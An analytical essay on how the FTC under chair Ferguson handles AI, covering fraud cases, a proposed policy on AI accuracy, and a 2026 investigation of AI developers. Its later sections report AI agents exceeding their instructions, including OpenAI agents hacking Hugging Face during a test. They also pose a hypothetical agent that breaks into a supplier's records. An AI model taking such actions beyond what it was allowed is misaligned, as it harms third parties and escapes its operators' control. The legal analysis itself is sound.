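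Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open a store and made them spend tens of thousands more on inventory. The FTC alleged that customers lost at least $25 million. According to the FTC, the settlement permanently bans the company and its owners from selling business opportunities or business coaching. It includes a $25 million judgment, part of which the agency suspended because the defendants could not pay. The defendants had to hand over money in bank accounts and the proceeds of property sales.

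FBA Machine had called its offer "risk-free". Its owner had changed its name from Passive Scaling after customers demanded refunds and sued. The FTC put customers' losses at more than $15.9 million in 2024. It obtained a permanent ban on selling business opportunities, a partly suspended $15.7 million judgment and the surrender of assets to compensate customers.

Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and finished stores for as much as $35,000. It advertised that clients could make $10,000 a month, and the FTC alleged that it had no evidence for this. The agency gave no total for the losses when it announced the lawsuit. The FTC later announced that the company and its owner had agreed to be banned from selling business opportunities and to give up assets for refunds.

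The judgments against Ascend and FBA Machine total nearly $41 million, but customers will get less. The FTC did not say in either announcement what the surrendered assets were worth.

Ferguson's fraud program also relies partly on rules set in advance, and it works better because earlier commissions wrote them. The FTC (2025) sued Ascend partly under its Business Opportunity Rule, which tells sellers what they must disclose. The agency can seek refunds when a seller breaks such a rule, which is why Ferguson would not give up the draft rules on earnings claims.

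### AI cases since January 2025

Ferguson's FTC has kept bringing cases of this kind. In March 2025 it sued Click Profit, a group of four people and eight companies that promised customers hundreds of thousands of dollars or more in "passive income" from online stores. Melton's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme* groups the case with FBA Machine and notes that Click Profit boasted of an AI supercomputer. The FTC later announced a settlement requiring the operators to give up cash, real estate and personal property to compensate customers. Under Khan, the agency had brought a similar case against Automators, which also used claims about AI to sell online storefronts.

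Workado is a better test of how the agency handles a claim about AI itself. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. It said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. In the company's own tests, it was right 53.2% of the time on other text, which is close to chance. The order requires Workado to have evidence for its claims about detecting AI.

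The Workado case shows Ferguson's approach at its most convincing. The agency compared an advertised accuracy figure with an internal one and did not have to decide how accurate such a tool should be. A company may still sell a detector that is right 53% of the time if it is honest about that accuracy. Workado's file number comes only 40 after Rytr's, which suggests that the investigation began under Khan.

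The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025. The company claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service representatives and, together with its other services, earn buyers large sums. The FTC alleged that customers did not make the promised profits or even recover what they had paid, and it challenged the company's refund guarantees. The agency asked a court to stop the company's claims. In March 2026, Mufarrige still described its accusations as allegations.

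Cleo AI, a cash-advance company, agreed in March 2025 to pay $17 million over claims about how much money customers could get and how quickly. Mufarrige presents it as an AI case, but the deception would have been the same at a company that used no AI. The case fits Ferguson's view that the FTC should treat AI like any other product, but counting it among his "AI cases" exaggerates how much the agency is doing about AI.

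Many of the fraud cases have no obvious need to be called AI cases. In January 2026 the agency settled with the sellers of business opportunities and credit repair programs that had allegedly cost consumers nearly $50 million, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settles With Defendants Marketing Allegedly Deceptive Biz Opps* (2026). The remedy was again a permanent ban and the sale of the defendants' assets.

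### Personalized prices

Ferguson has moved closest to Khan on companies that use personal data and algorithms to charge customers different prices. Khan's FTC began a 6(b) study of the practice in July 2024. Within days of becoming chair, Ferguson ended five of the agency's requests for public input, including one on this subject. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Pulls Five Biden-Era Actions From Public Comment* (2025) quoted Alvaro Bedoya, then a Democratic commissioner, as saying that instead of letting the American people speak to him, Ferguson had "shut them out".

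By April 2026 Ferguson was taking more interest in personalized pricing. He told the senators that the FTC had opened an investigation when it learned of an alleged pricing experiment at the delivery company Instacart, which soon announced it was ending the experiment. The agency had also just issued an advance notice for a possible rule on grocery delivery fees, which included many questions about personalized prices. Khan had opened her surveillance rulemaking with the same kind of notice, though on a much broader subject. Ferguson could not say when the pricing study would be finished.

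In August 2026 the FTC proposed an enforcement policy that would push companies to disclose personalized pricing. Forkast pointed out that the agency cannot ban the practice this way. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted in IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*, called the proposal "two years too late and not nearly enough". Palomarez (2026), by contrast, complained in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg* that Ferguson was continuing Khan's regulation of business.

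Palomarez has a point, though he overstates it. Ferguson can defend a duty to disclose as part of the law of deception, because hiding something that matters to buyers can mislead them. But a policy that sets out in advance what every seller should disclose looks much like the guidance his officials used to criticize.

| | Khan | Ferguson |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about AI | Sued DoNotPay and the storefront sellers | Backed those cases, settled the storefront ones and added Workado and Air AI |
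| Tools open to misuse | Charged Rytr without alleging that it knew of fraud | Requires knowledge or reason to know; set the Rytr order aside |
| Harm without deception | Used unfairness against Rite Aid | Wants evidence of substantial injury; his model AI cases all involve deception |
| Rulemaking | Opened the surveillance proceeding and pursued an AI pricing rule, but finished neither | Closed her AI rulemakings; opened narrower ones on fees |
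| Market studies | Studied AI partnerships and personalized pricing | Backed most of the partnerships report; began a study of chatbots and children |

### Small sellers and large developers

None of the companies that Ferguson's FTC sued in these cases builds the leading AI models. Critics think the FTC is leaving out the companies that matter most. Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026) reported that she wanted investigations and new legislation as well as enforcement of existing law. Forkast adds that the FTC's AI cases catch companies that exaggerate what their products do, but not AI agents that behave badly.

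The five targets of Operation AI Comply under Khan were also not large companies, and Rite Aid, another target of her FTC, used AI but did not develop it. Her FTC examined the largest developers in its partnerships study, which led to a report but not a lawsuit.

The FTC argues that fraud cases help the whole AI industry. Mufarrige said in 2025 that people will not widely adopt AI if they cannot trust the market for it, so punishing those who lie about it also helps honest developers. He denied that promoting AI meant doing nothing, and called fighting fraud the "bread-and-butter" work that had historically produced many of the FTC's best results. The agency has also ordered Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and four other companies to supply information for its chatbot study.

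The argument about trust is a good reason to bring fraud cases. People lost their savings to Ascend, and someone needed to stop it even though OpenAI is bigger. But people may also lose trust in AI because of what the largest developers do, so the argument doesn't justify bringing only fraud cases.

Ferguson's theory does not exempt those developers. A false claim about ChatGPT would violate Section 5 just as a false claim about Workado's detector would. The developers face less risk of enforcement when their products hurt people without any false claim, because Ferguson wants proof of injury in those cases, and much of the evidence is likely to be in the companies' own files.

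## Chatbots, state AI laws and AI agents as tests of the position

The FTC can demand those files under section 6(b). In September 2025 it used that power to study companion chatbots, which people treat as friends or confidants, and their effects on children and teenagers. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the companies had to report on their safety practices, data handling and how they made money.

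The study fits Ferguson's position easily. He wants the agency to learn the facts before it acts, and an order to answer questions does not tell anyone how to build a chatbot. But the study has been slow. It was still unfinished when he testified in April 2026, and that August the FTC's list of its AI-related statements included no findings from it.

Ferguson's response to bad findings is harder to predict. In January 2025, just before he became chair, the commission referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department. Ferguson objected that the complaint misread Section 5 and violated the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that Utah, Texas and Arkansas sued Snap at around the same time for advertising My AI as safe for young users when it allegedly gave them dangerous advice.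 If the FTC's complaint was similar, it was a false-advertising case much like the one against DoNotPay, and Ferguson's opposition is hard to explain. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who once advised Khan, concedes there may be an explanation.

### Executive Order 14365 and the accuracy statement

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a bill. President Trump then tried to get around those laws with Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when Section 5 preempts, or overrides, state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

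The order singled out Colorado, whose AI law required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The FTC missed its March deadline, and Colorado replaced the law in May. On 1 July 2026, Ferguson and Meador still voted 2–0 to publish the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Suppose a company sells software that predicts which borrowers will repay their loans, and advertises it as the most accurate available. The predictions turn out less favorable for one ethnic group. The company fears a discrimination suit, so it adjusts the model to even out the results, which makes it less accurate, and tells nobody. Under the FTC's theory, the company has deceived the lenders who bought the software, because they paid for its best prediction and didn't get it. The company could not use its attempt to comply with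 state law as a defense.

The commissioners apply the same reasoning to general chatbots. They argue that AI companies promise, explicitly or implicitly, to give the best answer they can, and that users rely on this promise. In their view, a company therefore misleads its users if it secretly trains its model to put an ideological aim ahead of accuracy. Their example is a developer who alters factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

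The proposal does not cover ordinary mistakes, which the industry calls hallucinations. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the commissioners also accept that AI systems balance accuracy against goals such as brevity, and that users may want inaccurate output, as in fiction. A company can avoid liability by prominently disclosing its aims other than accuracy, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

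### Whether this is ordinary deception law

Political bias in a chatbot can be fraud. If a company advertises a politically neutral chatbot and secretly instructs it to favor one party, the company has lied about its product. The FTC could prove this from the company's instructions, without deciding which party is right. Ferguson can also point to the IntelliVision case, where he held the company to its vague claim about "bias".

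Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), writing for a think tank that is usually skeptical of regulation, reject even this much in *Comments of TechFreedom*. They argue that the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without also policing accuracy and objectivity. In 2004 the FTC's Republican chair, Timothy Muris, declined to act on a complaint that Fox News was not "Fair and Balanced", because he could not evaluate the slogan without evaluating the news. Encyclopedias have long made bolder claims of impartiality than chatbots do, and the FTC never checked their articles for bias.

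They also regard most of the marketing that the FTC quotes as puffery, meaning praise too vague to prove false. It would be hard to disprove xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" or OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard" to make its systems more useful and reliable.

TechFreedom's argument is strong against cases that depend on the content of answers, but it goes too far if it protects a company that lies about the instructions it gives its model. Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly, as covering only what companies claim about their models, not what the models tell users. On his reading, a company may make its chatbot as left-wing as it likes, provided it does not imply otherwise.

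The commissioners too easily find that a company has implied otherwise. Moriarty compares the proposal with *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. The FTC's staff argued that selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe. The commission refused to call the company's silence deceptive, because on that theory almost any omission could be deceptive. It treated the danger as an unfairness problem instead, which meant looking at actual injuries. Moriarty suspects that Ferguson avoided an unfairness theory here because he distrusts claims of injury that nobody can measure.

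The evidence about what users expect is thin. The commissioners cite a *Forbes* column on research by Anthropic, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with its chatbot, Claude. They infer that the rest trust the system to pursue their objectives. But Szóka and colleagues note that people may skip checking because they are busy or care little about the answer. In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) complain that the commissioners cite no survey or consumer complaints. The groups add that AI companies openly advertise different things. Someone who picks "unfiltered" Grok over "safe" Claude presumably knows that the two will answer differently.

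There is also little evidence that companies do what the commissioners fear. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) found that all but one of the examples were hypothetical, and the exception was an ordinary case about a company exaggerating what its product could do. In Rytr, Ferguson faulted the majority for not producing a single fake review that someone had posted. By that standard, the FTC should find at least one secretly distorted chatbot before it warns a whole industry. The comparison is a little unfair to the commissioners, because a policy statement is not a complaint and they did ask the public for examples, though they drafted the theory without waiting for the answers.

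The three groups also question what it means to "alter" a truthful output. After its initial training, a language model is a poor assistant, and developers have to teach it how to answer questions and which answers to prefer. This requires value judgments, so there is no unaltered, truthful version. The argument is right about chatbots in general, but it matters less for the lending software, where one can compare predictions with what borrowers repaid.

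The groups would accept some disclosure rules, such as a law requiring companies to publish the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its chatbot. Such a law would inform users without making a company call its own product biased. It would also regulate AI in advance, which Ferguson presumably does not want.

### Whether Section 5 overrides Colorado's law

The case for preemption is the weakest part of the proposal. Section 5 does not expressly override state law, so the commissioners rely on a conflict between the two. They argue that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with a federal ban on deception. That is true, but they have not identified such a law.

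Their own advice on disclosure further weakens their argument. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* notes that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by telling users clearly that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy, so complying with both is not impossible.

The remaining argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of Congress. Moriarty reports that Ferguson, when he was Virginia's solicitor general, called this kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine". The commissioners cite one case to support the argument, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law because Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over interstate natural gas. Section 5 gives the FTC no comparable control over AI.

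The new Colorado law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also milder than a reader of the proposal would expect. It covers AI that materially influences decisions on matters like jobs, housing and loans. Developers must supply documentation, and companies using the systems must notify the people affected. The commissioners still object that the law exposes developers to liability for discrimination by their customers.

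This is close to Ferguson's complaint about Rytr, and it is a fair worry. But the three groups point out that under the law a developer can be liable only for uses the developer intended, marketed, configured or otherwise provided for. Such a developer has good reason to know how its customers will use the product, so Colorado's limit is close to the one Ferguson himself proposed.

The objections came from groups with different politics. The Washington Legal Foundation warned against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), and the International Center for Law & Economics doubted the deception theory and the preemption argument. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed that consumers value accuracy but asked the FTC to start again, arguing in part that state and federal law can coexist.

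### Ferguson's complaint about de facto rules

Ferguson himself made a good argument against this kind of document on 12 July 2024, when he dissented from a policy statement the commission issued that month. The statement concerned contract clauses that could stop franchise owners from speaking up about the companies whose brands they use. Ferguson wrote that an agency goes too far when it tries to "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". He objected that this bypasses the safeguards of rulemaking and denies businesses a chance to challenge the rule in court before it affects them.

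TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter sent in March, quoted Ferguson's dissent to him and asked the FTC to take public comments. The agency did so in July, which addresses part of his old complaint but not the part about the courts. A developer who thinks the theory is wrong may have to wait for the FTC to sue, and many will find it cheaper to change the product or add a disclaimer.

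The three groups fear that this is the purpose. They accuse the administration of treating companies differently based on their politics, and point out that the FTC had taken no public action against xAI after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Whatever its cause, that incident resembles undisclosed steering more closely than any of the commissioners' hypotheticals does.

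When he announced the proposal, Ferguson said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. Comments closed on 31 July, and the proposal was not yet final at the end of August. If the policy covered only companies that break a specific promise about their models, it would fit his position. As written, it treats nearly every AI company as having made a promise and specifies in advance what they should all disclose. Moriarty notes that a later commission could use the same reasoning to enforce users' unstated expectations about privacy, or about whether a chatbot takes money for its recommendations. That would be much closer to general AI regulation than Ferguson says he wants.

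### The investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. A senior official told Reuters that the investigation was industry-wide and that the FTC planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC also wanted information from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The FTC Act generally does not cover nonprofits, so METR is more plausibly a witness than a target.

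The investigation followed reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond their instructions. In one incident, agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to that summer, and Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that it began before the OpenAI incident. The official told Reuters that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the hack made the matter more urgent.

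On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. According to an anonymous source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

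Ferguson has always preferred investigations under existing law to regulation, but the breadth of this one is less typical of him. He usually wants the government to identify specific injurious conduct, and an industry-wide search for potential dangers seems more like a study. The FTC also requested marketing materials and privacy policies, which suggests that it is looking for ordinary false claims as well.

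### Who answers for an agent

At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for harm if those tests lead to hacks. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, summarized his view as holding human operators, not their tools, accountable. This follows from his 2024 statement that it should usually make no difference whether a person or software made a decision.

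It is also consistent with his dissent in Rytr. Rytr's customers decided whether to post a fake review, so Ferguson wanted proof that the company knew, or had reason to know, what they were doing. When a developer runs its own agent in its own test, no customer is involved. The developer chooses the task, the safeguards and when to start, so the FTC would be charging it for its own conduct and would not need the doctrine of means and instrumentalities.

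If a customer tells an agent to break into someone's bank account, the reasoning in Rytr applies fairly directly. The customer is the wrongdoer, and the developer's liability depends on the same test of what it knew.

Neither principle works well when the customer's request is innocent. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent breaks into a supplier's private records to compare prices. The shop owner did not ask for a break-in and may have had no way to foresee one, while the developer trained the agent but did not choose the task. Ferguson's remark about people who instruct agents might imply that the shop owner is responsible, which seems harsh. Holding the developer responsible seems fairer if it knew from its own tests that its agents did such things. But the developer would then have known about a defect in its product, whereas the Rytr dissent was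 about knowledge of a customer's wrongdoing.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts warn existing US law may not cover rogue agents. This uncertainty is likely to matter more as businesses hand more work to agents.

### What the FTC would have to prove

Even if someone is responsible for an agent's actions, the FTC would still have to prove deception or unfairness to establish a violation of Section 5, which is not a law against hacking.

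The FTC might find deception if a developer told customers that its agents could not leave a test environment when the developer's own records showed that they had. That would resemble Workado, where test results contradicted an advertised claim. A general boast would be harder to use, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which the FTC quoted in its accuracy proposal. Whether Claude is secure is easier to test than whether it is accurate in a political argument, but the FTC would still have to show what customers took "secure" to mean.

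A deception case would also be a poor fit for the victims of a hack. People who used Hugging Face may never have read OpenAI's promises about its agents, and so may not have relied on them. Any harm they suffered came from what OpenAI's agents did to a third party.

The FTC's unfairness authority suits them better. Hugging Face's users could hardly have avoided an attack on the platform by another company's agents. The FTC would have to show that the attack caused or was likely to cause them substantial injury, such as stolen data or lost money. When officials confirmed the investigation, they did not publicly identify anyone who had lost either. The agency would also have to weigh the injury against the benefits of the conduct. Testing an agent's hacking ability can help a developer find dangers before releasing the product, but that hardly justifies a test that reaches outsiders if a better-contained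 one would have taught the developer as much.

Ferguson has asked for evidence of actual harm. If he applies his own standard, the FTC will have to build such a case on what particular agents have already done. The warnings that AI agents might take over the internet would not be enough, because they are forecasts about future models.

The remedy may be the hardest part to reconcile with Ferguson's position. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 or win refunds from it, so the most likely result of a successful case is an order governing future conduct. An order against false safety claims would resemble the one against DoNotPay. But if the violation is a badly contained test, the natural remedy is to require better containment, and the FTC would then have to decide how OpenAI should test its agents.
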